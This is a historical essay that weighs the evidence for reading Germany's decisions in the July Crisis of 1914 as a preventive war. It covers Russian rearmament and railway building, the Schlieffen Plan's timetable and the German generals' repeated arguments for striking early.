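# German Fear of Rising Russian Power in July 1914 as a Case of Preventive War

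## The July Crisis and the meaning of preventive war

The July Crisis lasted from 28 June 1914, when a Bosnian Serb nationalist killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, to 4 August, when Britain entered the First World War. Early in the crisis, Germany promised to back its ally Austria-Hungary against Serbia even if Russia came to Serbia's defence, and so accepted a high risk of a war among all the great powers. Germany's generals argued that Russia was rearming and would be too strong to fight by about 1917, so if a war had to come, it had better come soon. Some civilian leaders reasoned the same way. The German decision has therefore become a standard case in the study of preventive war, but German leaders also had other motives, and historians still disagree about how much of the decision the fear of Russia explains.

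### Preventive and preemptive war

A state starts a preventive war because a rival is growing stronger and it expects a later war to go worse. It starts a preemptive war because it believes an enemy attack is imminent. If a government learns that its neighbour's troops are boarding trains for the frontier and will attack within days, striking first is preemptive. If the neighbour plans no attack but is building railways that in three years will bring its army to the frontier in half the time, attacking now to avoid fighting at that disadvantage is preventive.

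In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy distinguishes preemption from prevention by motive. Preemptors do not want war but feel they have no choice, while preventers want war soon to avoid the risk of a worse one later. Preventers fear that decline will weaken their bargaining power, embolden their rival to demand more, and eventually lead to a war on bad terms. They care less about the immediate dispute than about the underlying balance of power.

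Governments have an interest in blurring the difference between "preventive" and "pre-emptive" war. When Moran (2002) wrote *Preventive War and the Crisis of July, 1914*, American officials were describing action against distant dangers as "pre-emptive", and he describes their critics' complaint that the word shifts the blame for violence onto the other side. He keeps to the older usage, in which a preventive war is fought to forestall a threat that is foreseeable but still some way off.

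Levy also has a reservation about the phrase "preventive war". Most wars have several causes, and nobody has settled how strong the preventive motive must be for the whole war to be called preventive. He knows of no war in which that motive was sufficient on its own. So he prefers to speak of a preventive motive or strategy, and when he does call an actual war preventive, he means that this motive was its primary cause. This is a fairly demanding test for 1914. It is easy to find men in Berlin saying "better now than later", but a historian must also show that this thought weighed more with them than anything else.

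### The alliances, the leaders and the German war plan

The great powers were divided into two groups. Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy formed the Triple Alliance, though Italy stayed neutral when the war came. The Entente consisted of France and Russia, which had been allies since the 1890s, and Britain, which had aligned itself with both without promising to fight for either. Russia had no treaty obliging it to defend Serbia, but it saw itself as the protector of the Slavic peoples. An Austro-Hungarian attack on Serbia might therefore bring in Russia, a Russian attack on Austria-Hungary would bring in Germany, and a German war with Russia would probably bring in France.

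Emperor Wilhelm II approved Germany's major decisions and wrote his first reactions in the margins of dispatches. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the Chancellor, headed the civilian government and directed policy through most of the crisis. Gottlieb von Jagow ran the Foreign Office under him. Kurt Riezler, the Chancellor's close aide, kept a diary that has become a main source on Bethmann Hollweg's thinking. Helmuth von Moltke the younger had headed the General Staff, which planned Germany's wars, since 1906. Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, his counterpart in Vienna, had long wanted a war with Serbia. Sergei Sazonov was the Russian foreign minister, and Raymond Poincaré, the French President, was determined to keep the alliance with Russia firm.

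Germany had to expect a war on two fronts, and the General Staff's answer to that problem goes by the name of the Schlieffen Plan, after Moltke's predecessor Alfred von Schlieffen, who set it down in a memorandum of December 1905. Stein (2021), in *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)*, describes the design. The German armies would pass round the French border fortresses by marching through Belgium and the Netherlands, destroy the French army south-west of Paris about forty days after mobilising, and then turn east against Russia. Schlieffen never worked out the eastern half. He was also writing just when defeat by Japan and a revolution at home had crippled the Russian army. Moltke kept the outline and changed a good deal within it. He spared the Netherlands, so that a blockaded Germany could go on trading through Dutch ports, and this squeezed the advance into a narrow corridor that made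 an immediate surprise attack on the Belgian fortress of Liège necessary. He put eight new divisions into the defence of Alsace-Lorraine. In 1913 he cancelled the alternative plan for a main deployment in the east, and from then on Germany could not fight Russia without first attacking France. (Terence Zuber has argued that Schlieffen's plans were flexible and basically defensive, and that no "Schlieffen Plan" ever existed; most specialists disagree.)

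This plan had Germany strike France first, on the assumption that France would attack as soon as German troops were busy elsewhere. Moran sees a strong preemptive element in it, and it was not a plan for preventive war. But its timetable created a temptation to start one, because Germany could safely leave its eastern provinces almost undefended only while Russia mobilised slowly. Russia was getting faster, and its army expansion, the Great Programme, was due for completion around 1917. Moran adds that no power was seeking war with Germany in 1914 and that German leaders knew it. If he is right, the decisions of early July cannot count as preemption.

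### The crisis by date

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, aged nineteen, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand and his wife Sophie in Sarajevo, the capital of Bosnia, which Austria-Hungary had annexed in 1908. The conspirators had trained in Belgrade and carried weapons from a Serbian state arsenal. They were backed by the "Black Hand", a secret society of Serbian officers, and by the head of Serbian military intelligence. The Serbian government had not sanctioned the plot (Mombauer, 2018, *July Crisis 1914*), but Vienna presumed Serbian guilt at once. The next day Conrad demanded mobilisation against Serbia, which Franz Ferdinand had opposed. The foreign minister, Leopold von Berchtold, agreed that it was a good time to settle with Serbia but first wanted to know what Germany would do.

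The German ambassador in Vienna at first advised caution. Wilhelm read his report and wrote angrily in the margin that this was none of the ambassador's business, and the ambassador changed his tone. On 5 July Berchtold's envoy, Alexander von Hoyos, reached Berlin with a memorandum and a letter from the Austrian Emperor. Wilhelm told the Austro-Hungarian ambassador that Germany would stand by its ally even in a war with Russia, and that Vienna should not delay. Bethmann Hollweg confirmed this promise, which historians call the blank cheque, on 6 July.

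German leaders issued the blank cheque on assumptions that Mulligan (2015), in *Germany's Blank Cheque to Austria-Hungary*, calls faulty. They thought that Austria-Hungary was ready to strike immediately and would present Europe with an accomplished fact, that Russia was not yet militarily ready to risk a general war, and that the Tsar would not defend a state accused of sheltering the killers of an heir to a throne.

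Vienna was slow to act. On 7 July its ministers agreed to provoke a war by sending Serbia demands that it would have to refuse; only the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, objected. Berchtold admitted that Russia might join in, but he considered a clash with Russia unavoidable in the long run and argued that the monarchy should get ahead of its enemies while it still could. This was preventive reasoning from an Austro-Hungarian minister. Vienna then waited because soldiers were away on harvest leave and the country needed the harvest. Poincaré was also about to visit St Petersburg, and Berchtold did not want the French and Russian leaders to be together when the news arrived. According to the Western Front Association's *The July crisis, 1914*, Poincaré used a reception during the visit to warn the Austro-Hungarian ambassador that Serbia had a friend in Russia, and Russia an ally in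 France.

The Austro-Hungarian envoy in Belgrade delivered the ultimatum at six in the evening on 23 July, when Poincaré was about to sail for home. It gave Serbia forty-eight hours to reply. Its ten demands included that Serbia suppress anti-Habsburg publications, dismiss hostile officers and officials, and let Austro-Hungarian agencies help put down subversion on Serbian soil. The envoy had orders to break off relations whatever the answer. Serbia accepted almost everything, and when Wilhelm read the reply, he thought there was no longer a reason for war. Austria-Hungary still declared war on 28 July and began to shell Belgrade.

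Sazonov had concluded from the text of the ultimatum that war was unavoidable. On 24 July the Russian ministers decided to ask Vienna for more time, to advise Serbia not to resist an invasion, and to seek permission for a partial mobilisation. Preliminary military measures came into force early on 26 July. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, proposed mediation several times, but Berlin gave his proposals only half-hearted support and Vienna ignored them. Germany's declared policy was localisation, which meant keeping the war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. Historians dispute whether Berlin was sincere. Bethmann Hollweg tried to restrain Vienna only at the very end of the month, once it was clear that Britain would also fight. Meanwhile, Germany's military leaders were urging their Austro-Hungarian colleagues to hurry.

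Russia's order for general mobilisation on 30 July changed the German argument. Each day that Russia mobilised used up part of the time the war plan allowed for beating France, so a German general could now press for haste on something close to preemptive grounds, whatever he had thought three weeks before. On 31 July Germany demanded that Russia stop mobilising, and on 1 August it declared war on Russia. For a few hours a mistaken report from the ambassador in London suggested that Britain might stay neutral, and some in Berlin tried to send the army only east, but Moltke had cancelled the plan for an eastern deployment the year before. German troops entered Luxembourg on 2 August. Germany declared war on France on 3 August and invaded Belgium on 4 August, and Britain declared war on Germany the same day.

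### Three claims about German motives

People who say that Germany fought a preventive war in 1914 may be asserting any of the following, and often assert all of them together:

1. German leaders believed that power was shifting to Russia.
2. That belief made them accept a risk of general war.
3. They wanted the general war.

Most historians accept that German leaders feared Russia's growing power. Mombauer, Moran and Mulligan all attribute some form of this fear to them and disagree only about what it led to. The fear may have been exaggerated, but a mistaken fear can still start a war. Mombauer notes that London and Paris also worried about how strong Russia would become, and concluded that they could not risk abandoning it. The fear alone therefore cannot explain what Berlin did.

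Fear of Russia was one of several possible motives for the risk Germany took in July 1914. Mulligan thinks that Bethmann Hollweg had taken the possibility of a general war into account when he backed Vienna, and that he judged it better for such a war to come in 1914 than several years later. Moran holds that Germany wanted a local confrontation that would break the Franco-Russian alliance, and was willing to risk a continental war for it because Russian modernisation was about to make the German war plan unworkable. Such interpretations are known as "calculated risk". But Bethmann Hollweg himself remarked that if Russia or France backed down, Germany would still have a chance to split the Entente, which would have been worthwhile even if the Russian army had not been growing. Germany also had reason to support its only dependable great-power ally, which was weakening. To show that fear of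 Russia was decisive, one has to argue that Berlin would have refused the risk without it, and no document can settle that directly.

The third claim is the most contested. It is most closely associated with Fritz Fischer, who argued in the 1960s that Germany's leaders had deliberately unleashed a premeditated war. Mombauer, in *Guilt or Responsibility?*, a 2015 review of the controversy, reports that few historians ever accepted this entirely, although by the 1980s most agreed that Germany bore a larger share of responsibility than the other great powers. Christopher Clark upset that agreement in 2012 with *The Sleepwalkers*, in which he finds men in every capital willing to seize an opportunity for war. His critics reply that he leaves out much of the evidence of German scheming before the war. Moran, who blames Germany heavily, still calls it absurd to say that Germany willed the world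 war. Levy, relying on Fischer, writes that German leaders wanted war to block the rise of Russia and insisted on letting Russia mobilise first.

Some of this disagreement arises because the claims refer to different men or different wars. Mombauer writes in her account of the crisis that most decision-makers in Vienna and Berlin did not want a European war but were willing to risk one. In her conclusion she writes that the Central Powers used Sarajevo as the trigger for a war they "had long wanted to fight". Both statements can be true if the first is mainly about the civilians and the second mainly about soldiers such as Conrad and Moltke, or if the war Vienna had long wanted was the one against Serbia.

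The rest of the argument depends on how likely German leaders thought a general war was when they promised to support Austria-Hungary. Mulligan says that they did not consider it probable on 5 July, and that when it became probable late in the month, Bethmann Hollweg and Wilhelm tried to amend the promise and failed. Moran says that only Russian concessions could have averted a general war, and that nobody in Berlin seriously expected Russia to make them. If Moran is right, accepting the risk of war was not very different from choosing it. The late and feeble attempts to pull back support Mulligan's view of Bethmann Hollweg and Wilhelm, but we can learn little from them about Moltke, who did not join in.

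## Russian rearmament, railways and the German war plan

The German generals' forecast for 1917 had a factual basis. Russia was enlarging its army, and France was lending it money to build railways towards the German border. It is harder to judge how far this would have changed the outcome of a war, which depends mostly on how many days each army needed to carry out its war plan.

Russia's rise was partly a recovery. After its defeat by Japan, Russia had four years of poor harvests and tight budgets, and the government needed several infantry divisions at home to deal with peasant unrest. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, calls Germany and Austria-Hungary unusually secure between 1904 and 1908. After 1909 good harvests calmed the countryside and filled the treasury, and the government spent much of the money on arms. So even a return to normal Russian strength would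 have upset the assumptions of Schlieffen's memorandum.

After 1909 the Russian state, with French help, got more military power out of a large and poor economy, but that economy was not overtaking Germany's. The Overshoot's *Russia's Industrialization and WWI*, an essay that uses long-run estimates of national income, puts the growth of Russia's population and average income at about the German rate. Meanwhile, the German economy went from 50 per cent larger than the French in 1903 to 64 per cent larger in 1913.

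An army going to war first mobilised, calling up reservists and bringing each unit to wartime strength, and then concentrated, moving its units by rail to the frontier. In 1910 Russia reorganised its army on a territorial system that made mobilisation quicker. Stevenson thinks this reform has the best claim to have started the arms race on land. Yet it also pulled troops back from the German border. According to the article on Russian war planning in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online, 128 infantry battalions moved from the border regions to the interior. Russia's war plan of that year was defensive. The reformers wanted an army that could act in any direction, but Berlin and Vienna focused on the quicker mobilisation.

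### The Great Programme

The best figures for the Great Programme come from French officers in St Petersburg, who reported home on their ally's army. *French Information on the Russian War Plans 1880-1914* (Luntinen 1984) uses their reports from the French military archives. Russia planned to raise its yearly intake of conscripts from 450,000 in 1913 to 585,000 in 1917, and its peacetime army from 1.28 million men to 1.7 million, an increase of about a third. The number of army corps in Europe would rise from 27 to 33. Each corps would have eighteen batteries of six field guns instead of twelve batteries of eight, raising its total from 96 guns to 108. Across all the corps in Europe, that works out to an increase from roughly 2,590 field guns to 3,560. Russia also planned more heavy artillery and 26 new cavalry regiments.

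Most of the new units were planned for later years. Eighteen of the cavalry regiments were scheduled for 1916 and 1917, and a new corps for Kiev was not due until 1915 or 1916. When the war broke out, Russia had set up one new corps, in Warsaw, and one rifle brigade, in Finland.

The sources differ slightly on the dates. According to 1914-1918-Online, the Tsar approved the programme in October 1913, the ministries spent more than half a year settling it among themselves, and final approval came on 7 July 1914 (24 June in the Russian calendar). Stevenson gives the same July date and attributes the approval to the legislature. Luntinen dates the programme from 1913 to 1917, while 1914-1918-Online gives it a four-year term, which would run into 1918 if it began with the final vote. "1917" is therefore a fair shorthand for when most of the new strength would have been in place.

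Bethmann Hollweg confirmed the blank cheque on 6 July, one day before Russia finally adopted the programme that German generals feared. Berlin already had information on Russia's growing strength. Stevenson cites a General Staff paper of 4 July entitled "The Growing Power of Russia", which is now among the Foreign Office's records. German planners were taking into account a programme that Russia had not yet fully enacted, as military planners usually do.

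### The French railway loan

The French General Staff thought the alliance's great weakness was Russia's slowness. France expected to face the main German attack and needed Russian troops on German soil before that attack succeeded. French officers drew up a list of improvements to the Russian railways, and Poincaré raised it with Sazonov and the Tsar when he visited St Petersburg in August 1912. The officers reckoned that doubling the track on two of the lines would alone gain four days.

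Russia lacked the money for the building programme, so in 1913 it negotiated a loan with France. Luntinen gives the sum as 400 to 500 million roubles a year in one place and 500 million francs a year in another. The figure in francs must be right, or nearly so, because he puts the cost of the whole programme at about 2,500 million francs over five or six years, which equals five instalments of 500 million. A rouble was worth well over two francs, so a loan of the size given in roubles would have far exceeded that cost.

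The French loan required Russia to start at once on the strategic lines that the two general staffs had agreed in 1912, and to finish them within four years. In August 1913 the French chief of staff, Joseph Joffre, and his Russian counterpart, Yakov Zhilinsky, extended the list to 5,330 kilometres of strategic lines, plus about the same length of commercial lines. Vladimir Kokovtsov, Russia's prime minister and finance minister, had expected only some short lines, and he spent the rest of the year trying to exchange part of the military list for track that would help the economy. France could put pressure on him because the loan was issued in yearly instalments on the Paris exchange, and the French government had to authorise each one.

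Stevenson dates the railway agreement to December 1913 and writes that by 1917-18 it would have let Russia carry its mobilised divisions to the frontier up to 30 per cent faster. He cites two letters from Moltke to Bethmann Hollweg, dated 15 December 1913 and 11 July 1914, so the Chancellor heard about the agreement almost as soon as it existed. The 30 per cent figure also appears to be the German General Staff's own estimate, which makes it good evidence of what Berlin feared but weaker evidence of what Russian engineers would have achieved.

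### Forty days in the west

The German plan left only a small force in the east during the forty days that Schlieffen had allowed for beating France, so it depended on how many Russians could attack in that time.

Estimates of Russian speed vary a great deal. In 1906 German intelligence thought that Russia would need thirty days to mobilise. The Russian General Staff put the figure at sixteen to eighteen days in 1911 and at thirteen to fifteen in 1913, against twelve days for Germany and sixteen for Austria-Hungary (all these figures are in 1914-1918-Online). Yet Cvetkovski (2014), in *Railways (Russian Empire)*, writes that Russia took a month or more to mobilise and concentrate its troops. These numbers seem to measure different things. The low ones fit a first attack by the corps that lived near the frontier, and the high ones fit the arrival of nearly the whole army. Luntinen's French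 reports contain both, and together with the German figures they give this timetable for a war in 1913 or 1914:

| Day of mobilisation | What the planners expected |
|---|---|
| 11 | France opens its offensive with nearly its whole army |
| 12 | German forces are ready for action against Russia |
| 15 | Eight or nine Russian corps face East Prussia and begin to advance |
| 20 | Eleven Russian corps face Germany, nine face Austria-Hungary and four wait at Brest-Litovsk |
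| 23 to 30 | Russia opens its full offensive on both fronts |
| About 40 | Germany completes the destruction of the French army |

In 1914 Germany could expect a partial Russian attack about twenty-five days before it had finished its campaign against France, and an attack by the full Russian army ten to seventeen days before. This was uncomfortable, but the General Staff accepted it. When Russia attacked East Prussia, fifteen German infantry divisions and one cavalry division faced twenty-six Russian divisions, about a third of them cavalry.

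Only a rough calculation is possible for 1917–18. Taking the whole 30 per cent off the date of the full offensive moves it from days 23–30 to days 16–21. This overstates Russia's gain, since better railways would not shorten the time needed to call up reservists. On this estimate, Germany would have had to hold off the full Russian army for nineteen to twenty-four days while still fighting France.

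Track capacity limited how quickly Russia could move its army to the frontier. An army corps needed about 130 trains. A double-track line could carry 32 to 36 military trains a day and a single-track line at most 14, so one corps filled a double line for about four days and a single line for more than nine. Only eight lines ran from the interior to the frontier, and several corps had to use each one in turn. The railways also needed five or six days to switch from civilian to military traffic, and even then they had to keep a quarter of their capacity for civilian use.

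The days Germany stood to lose to faster Russian mobilization worried its planners more than the added men. Six extra corps would need some 780 extra trains. On the old railways, most of those men would have travelled last and reached the front when Germany, if all went well, was already bringing its armies back from France. On the new railways, they would have arrived while a handful of German divisions stood alone in the east. The number of men Russia promised to send against Germany had hardly changed in twenty years. The Franco-Russian military convention of 1892 set it at 700,000 to 800,000, and in August 1913 Zhilinsky promised Joffre 800,000 and added a firm date, the fifteenth day of mobilization.

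Extra men did matter if they were stationed near the border in peacetime. Joffre told Zhilinsky that the Russian troops around Warsaw should threaten Germany even before a war, and Zhilinsky replied that a new corps was forming there. That corps was one of the few parts of the programme that Russia had carried out by August 1914.

Russian planners had also seen the gap in the German plan. In the debate over the 1912 war plan, the staff officer Yuri Danilov argued for a concentrated attack on East Prussia, reasoning that the German advance on Paris would give Russia a sixty-day window. The Russian army chose a compromise and prepared to invade both East Prussia and Austria-Hungary without waiting for general mobilisation to finish.

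In 1912 the German General Staff studied attacking Russia first and rejected the idea. According to a French analysis of the study, which Luntinen found, German armies could start an eastern offensive on the eighteenth day and reach a line from Kiev to Vilna by the thirty-fifth. But the Russians would probably retreat into the interior, and by the forty-fifth day there would still be no decision, while the French would be attacking in the west. The following year Moltke dropped the eastern deployment altogether.

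### The German army laws and German money

Germany had been arming too. Its government had put the navy first for more than a decade, but the fleet proved a poor means of pressure on France in the second Moroccan crisis. In the winter of 1911-12 the government therefore turned back to the army, which led to the army law of 1912. The law of 1913 followed the First Balkan War, in which Serbia and Montenegro took land from the Ottoman Empire and alarmed Austria-Hungary. Stevenson interprets both laws, and the 1914 plans for eastern fortresses and trunk railways, as attempts to keep Germany able to carry out its strategy of attacking France first.

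The German army laws gained Germany some time but provoked a response. France answered the 1913 law by keeping its conscripts for three years instead of two, and Russia introduced the Great Programme, though its link to the Balkan crisis was looser. By the summer of 1914 Germany had already raised new divisions, while most of the Russian increase was still only planned. The laws had improved Germany's chances in a war in 1914, but they had also helped bring about the measures that would worsen those chances later.

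In the 1890s Germany had one and a half times France's population but a smaller standing army, and it left many of its conscripts at home. Stein attributes this to a long quarrel inside the army. The General Staff wanted more men, but the War Ministry feared that they would dilute the quality of the troops, and it followed the wishes of chancellors who used the army budget as a bargaining chip in parliament. Stevenson adds that the ministry worried about the troops' reliability, since it might need them against unrest at home. Moltke began demanding a massive increase only at the end of 1912, under the influence of Erich Ludendorff, an officer on his staff.

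The historian Niall Ferguson traces Germany's decision for war to its public finances in a 1994 article, extracts from which appear in Schools History's *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war*. He argues that German leaders went to war because they were convinced that they could not win the arms race on land. They were right, given the effort Germany was making, but the country had the wealth and the militarist feeling to support a much bigger one. The federal structure of the state prevented it. The Prussian Conservatives, who might have been expected to vote for more soldiers, joined the defenders of the separate German states in holding down the central government's revenue, and so its military spending. Ferguson concludes that more German spending on arms might have made war in 1914 less likely.

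Ferguson makes a related point in *The Pity of War*, in a passage that The Concord Review's *World War One* (2024) reprints. Riezler, the Chancellor's aide, had argued that the more nations armed, the greater the superiority a state would need before it chose war. Ferguson replies that a very small disadvantage, perhaps even a projected one, can be enough for the side losing the arms race to choose war. This fits 1914 well, because the Russian superiority that troubled Berlin was still three years away.

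I find nothing in Ferguson's argument to explain why Germany's rivals would not have responded. France and Russia both increased their armies after the German law of 1913, and there is no obvious reason why a larger law would have met a smaller response. Money was also not the only obstacle, if the War Ministry did not want the men and the Chief of the General Staff did not press for them until late 1912. Stevenson thinks that domestic resistance to army laws was weakening by then in any case. Ferguson makes a stronger case that Germany's relative decline had a political cause. If the government had also spent more on fortresses and railways in the east, a small army there could have held out for longer, which would have addressed Germany's shortage of time more directly than extra recruits.

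### The real state of the Russian army and railways

Russia's railways limited its ability to move the army that so alarmed German planners. Germany and Austria-Hungary together had thirty-two railway connections to the Russian border, fourteen of them double-track. Russia, according to Cvetkovski, had thirteen, only eight of which could carry traffic both ways at once. The system was already falling behind in peacetime. In the second half of 1913 about 7 per cent of the freight from the mines never left the stations, and the share rose a little in the following half-year. In December 1913 a Bulgarian officer estimated that Russia could complete its concentration by the seventeenth day. The British attaché Alfred Knox disagreed, writing that the Bulgarian had not allowed enough for "the stupidity and want of business capacity of the military and railway staffs", who never practised loading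 and unloading the troops.

Austro-Hungarian planners worried that Russia's railways would outpace their own. According to Rauchensteiner's *The First World War*, they counted 153 trains a day on their own side and 260 or more on the Russian, and expected to be at a growing disadvantage from the fifteenth day. The French figures give a somewhat lower Russian total. If the lines for which Luntinen has no figure ran like the others, the eight main lines could carry a little over 200 trains a day, and some of those would have gone to the German front. Even so, Russia could outpace Austria-Hungary. Russian railways were poor by German standards, but so were Austria-Hungary's, and any Russian corps that Austria-Hungary failed to hold would be a problem for Germany.

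By the time Joffre and Zhilinsky reviewed the railway work in August 1913, Russia had laid a second track from Orel to Warsaw and four tracks on the short stretch into Brest. Nobody can know whether the rest would have been ready on time. Kokovtsov's reluctance and Russia's record with large projects are reasons to doubt it, but the French money and the conditions attached to it are reasons to think much of it would have been.

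Luntinen judges the Russian army tolerably prepared for a first battle, a match for the Austro-Hungarian army and "not totally hopeless" against the German. Its weaknesses were in the command and behind the lines. The War Minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, had demolished stores and fortifications in Poland to suit the defensive plan of 1910, and when the army dropped that plan it had to improvise part of its offensive. The government also kept several corps out of the opening battle to watch peoples it did not trust.

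Russia's performance in the war was mixed. It attacked East Prussia early, as Zhilinsky had promised, and lost a whole army at Tannenberg. Luntinen blames incompetent commanders but thinks the attack still endangered Germany and affected the outcome on the Marne, where the French stopped the German advance. An article on Russia's war effort in 1914-1918-Online argues that the Russian army fought really badly at only a few moments. Steinberg (2015), in *Warfare 1914-1918 (Russian Empire)*, writes that its 1916 offensive all but finished the Austro-Hungarian army as a fighting force. With better railways and a third more men, this army would have been a serious opponent in 1917, but hardly the irresistible one that the German generals imagined.

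### Capability and intention

In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), historians and political scientists disagree about whether Russia's rearmament and railway building gave Germany good reason to be afraid. The historian Stephen Schuker thinks they did not. He writes that German leaders had no intelligence that Russia would turn hostile once it had rebuilt its army and railways. Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London, told Jagow in July 1914 that people had feared the Russian colossus since Bismarck's time and the threat had never materialised. Russia might have expanded in some other direction, or had a revolution. Schuker does not accept that a war is preventive when the danger is so vague and distant. He also notes that the banker Max Warburg and the shipowner Albert Ballin tried to persuade Wilhelm that Germany was growing stronger every year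 and could wait, an argument to which the economic figures gave some support.

In his introduction to the exchange, the political scientist Robert Jervis says that to a student of international relations, German fears about a rearmed Russia "do not look unreasonable". He grants that Germany may have had better policies available, but says it did have something to worry about.

Schuker's argument is mainly about Russia's intentions, while the railways and conscripts are evidence of its capabilities. The evidence on intentions is thin and mixed. Russian staff officers had long dreamed of taking Galicia from Austria-Hungary and the Straits from Turkey. In January 1914 the Tsar told the French ambassador that the road to Constantinople went through Berlin. In June a French captain attached to a Russian brigade reported that officers on the German frontier hoped for a war and a march on Berlin.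 But Luntinen, who reports all this, warns that the captain had heard only the talk of the officers' mess, and finds that the generals never managed to turn their dreams into government policy. The convention with France was defensive on paper. If Germany attacked France first, the Russian plan sent most of the army against Austria-Hungary. A war between Russia and Germany was therefore most likely to begin with a quarrel in the Balkans, and Berlin had some influence over whether Austria-Hungary picked one.

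Faster Russian mobilisation threatened the German war plan whatever Russia intended. An army that could reach the frontier in three weeks might invade Germany, or it might stop Germany from overrunning France, and France was lending money for the railways with the second purpose in mind. A German government that meant only to defend itself could have tolerated the new railways as long as Russia and France stayed peaceful, but the General Staff's only plan began with the destruction of France, so for it the railways were a disaster whether or not they stayed peaceful. Since Moltke and many of his colleagues already believed that war was inevitable, they no longer considered what Russia wanted. Luntinen adds that the preparations on both sides made this belief harder to shake, because neither would have trusted an offer of friendship from a neighbour whose war plans it knew.

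The German argument that the chance of victory would be gone by 1917 also assumed that Germany had such a chance in 1914. Schuker points out that the roads and railways of Belgium and northern France could take only 22 corps, while the German right wing needed 33 to break through before French reinforcements arrived. If that is correct, the plan would probably have failed even with Russia as slow to mobilize as it was in 1914, and the generals were hurrying to use an advantage they did not have.

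## What the German generals said about timing

German chiefs of staff had asked for preventive wars long before anyone in Berlin worried about 1917. Field Marshal Helmuth von Moltke the elder, who defeated France in 1870–71, soon came to believe that Germany would have to fight France and Russia together. He proposed a preventive war to Bismarck in 1875 and again in 1887, and Bismarck refused both times. Schlieffen proposed one in 1905, when Russia was weakened by defeat and revolution. Stein, in 1914-1918-online, thinks Schlieffen probably lost his post soon afterwards because of this demand.

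Chancellors could easily refuse a chief of staff who called for war, because he could only give advice and the General Staff was the weakest of the army's high authorities in peacetime. By 1912 such advice had failed three times. The younger Moltke, the field marshal's nephew, however, had more influence than his office gave him because Wilhelm trusted him personally. Mombauer, in *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War*, argues that he did more to push Germany into war than earlier writers thought. Some of them dismissed his warlike remarks as a weak man's attempts to sound decisive, but she replies that he made them too often for that, and with growing conviction.

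Historians know Moltke's views on timing mostly from what other people wrote down, because they have little of his own writing to check. After he died in June 1916, a former adjutant picked out the important ones from his papers. Moltke's widow published a selection of his letters and memoirs in 1922, when the question of war guilt dominated German politics, and Mombauer finds her edition thoroughly unreliable. In 1945 Moltke's eldest son burned most of what was left as the Russians reached Berlin.

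### The meeting of 8 December 1912

During the First Balkan War, in the autumn of 1912, Austria-Hungary seemed about to attack Serbia. Bethmann Hollweg told the German parliament on 2 December that Germany would stand by its ally. The next day Lord Haldane, a British minister speaking for Grey, warned the German ambassador that Britain was unlikely to stay out of a general war that began with an Austrian attack on Serbia, and would not let Germany crush France. Wilhelm read the ambassador's report on the morning of 8 December and summoned his military chiefs to the palace for eleven o'clock. Moltke came, with Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the Navy Office, and Vice Admiral August von Heeringen of the naval staff, but Bethmann Hollweg was absent. Admiral Georg Alexander von Müller, chief of the Emperor's naval cabinet, also attended and described the meeting in his diary.

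Wilhelm said Austria-Hungary had to deal firmly with the Serbs, and that if Russia supported them, Germany would have to fight. Moltke said he considered war inevitable, "the sooner, the better", but that the government should first do more to make a war against Russia popular. Tirpitz wanted to put war off for a year and a half. According to Müller, Moltke answered that the navy would not be ready even then, and that the army's position would keep getting worse because Germany was short of money and its opponents could arm faster.

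Moltke made this full preventive argument ten months before the Tsar approved the Great Programme, and before the French railway loan existed. He could already point to Russia's recovery and its quicker mobilisation, but he cannot have got the idea of an early war from the forecast for 1917. He already believed in it, and the new Russian plans gave him a date and better figures.

In the manuscript of his diary, Müller ended his entry by complaining that Moltke wanted war as soon as possible but did not act on it. Many historians did not know this for years, because the published edition stopped at the remark that the meeting had produced almost nothing. That made the meeting look like one of Wilhelm's empty outbursts. In a centenary round-table discussion by Levy, Mulligan and colleagues, John Röhl, the biographer of Wilhelm II, accuses the editor, Walter Görlitz, of falsifying the text.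 The best-known English translation is slightly misleading, because it says only that Moltke had not "concluded" that Germany should send Russia or France an ultimatum. In the German text, *Der „Kriegsrat“ (Dezember 1912)*, Müller calls the ultimatum the consequence that ought to follow, and says that it would unleash the war "with right on our side".

The entry is about as reliable as such evidence gets for what Moltke said. Müller was in the room and wrote at once and at length, the manuscript is in the military archive at Freiburg, and three other records of the meeting exist. But the entry is also evidence that the meeting did not decide on war, because Müller wanted that decision, heard the whole discussion, and left disappointed.

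Röhl published the evidence in 1969. He had given his manuscript to Fischer, who built his second large book on the war, *War of Illusions*, around it. Fischer wrote that the men at the palace had decided on war and only postponed its start, and he called the chapter "The Postponed War". He also claimed that Bethmann Hollweg had then come to agree with them, recommended an "energetic pro-war policy" to Wilhelm and told him that the government must prepare the nation psychologically for a great war.

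The historian Marc Trachtenberg, writing in Jervis and colleagues, checked Fischer's footnotes. Fischer's only evidence for a pro-war policy was a comment by Wilhelm that the Chancellor, who a year before would never have advised war, had got used to the idea of one. His evidence for psychological preparation was a memorandum that Bethmann Hollweg wrote on 14 December 1912. In it the Chancellor called the army's and navy's requests, at first sight, "entirely unfeasible". He insisted that the public should hear nothing of their preparations and that he would not tolerate a press campaign. Schuker, in the same exchange, defends Fischer and finds most of his readings of the documents convincing. Fischer's reading of this memorandum is hard to defend, although he did mention the ban on a press campaign in a footnote.

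In 1988 Fischer wrote that he had never claimed that Germany had planned the war long in advance, "not even by the 'War Council'" of December 1912. Trachtenberg finds this extraordinary, because Fischer's followers and opponents had all understood him to be making that claim. He quotes a passage of *War of Illusions* about the spring of 1913 in which Fischer speaks of a "decision in favour of a war" that "had already been made". Fischer had either forgotten his own wording or was abandoning the claim without admitting it. Almost no historian now argues that Germany planned the war long in advance.

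Röhl now says that Fischer was wrong to think the meeting scheduled a war for eighteen months later. In his view, Berlin had decided in early November to back Austria-Hungary even if this meant fighting Russia and France, and on 8 December the British warning frightened its leaders into drawing back. He still thinks the meeting mattered. It led to the army law of 1913, and two days after the meeting a general told Bethmann Hollweg that the new law implied "the firm intention of striking soon". Wilhelm also agreed to wait until the navy had widened the canal between the North Sea and the Baltic. The first of the navy's largest battleships passed through on 25 July 1914, and Röhl asks whether this was a coincidence.

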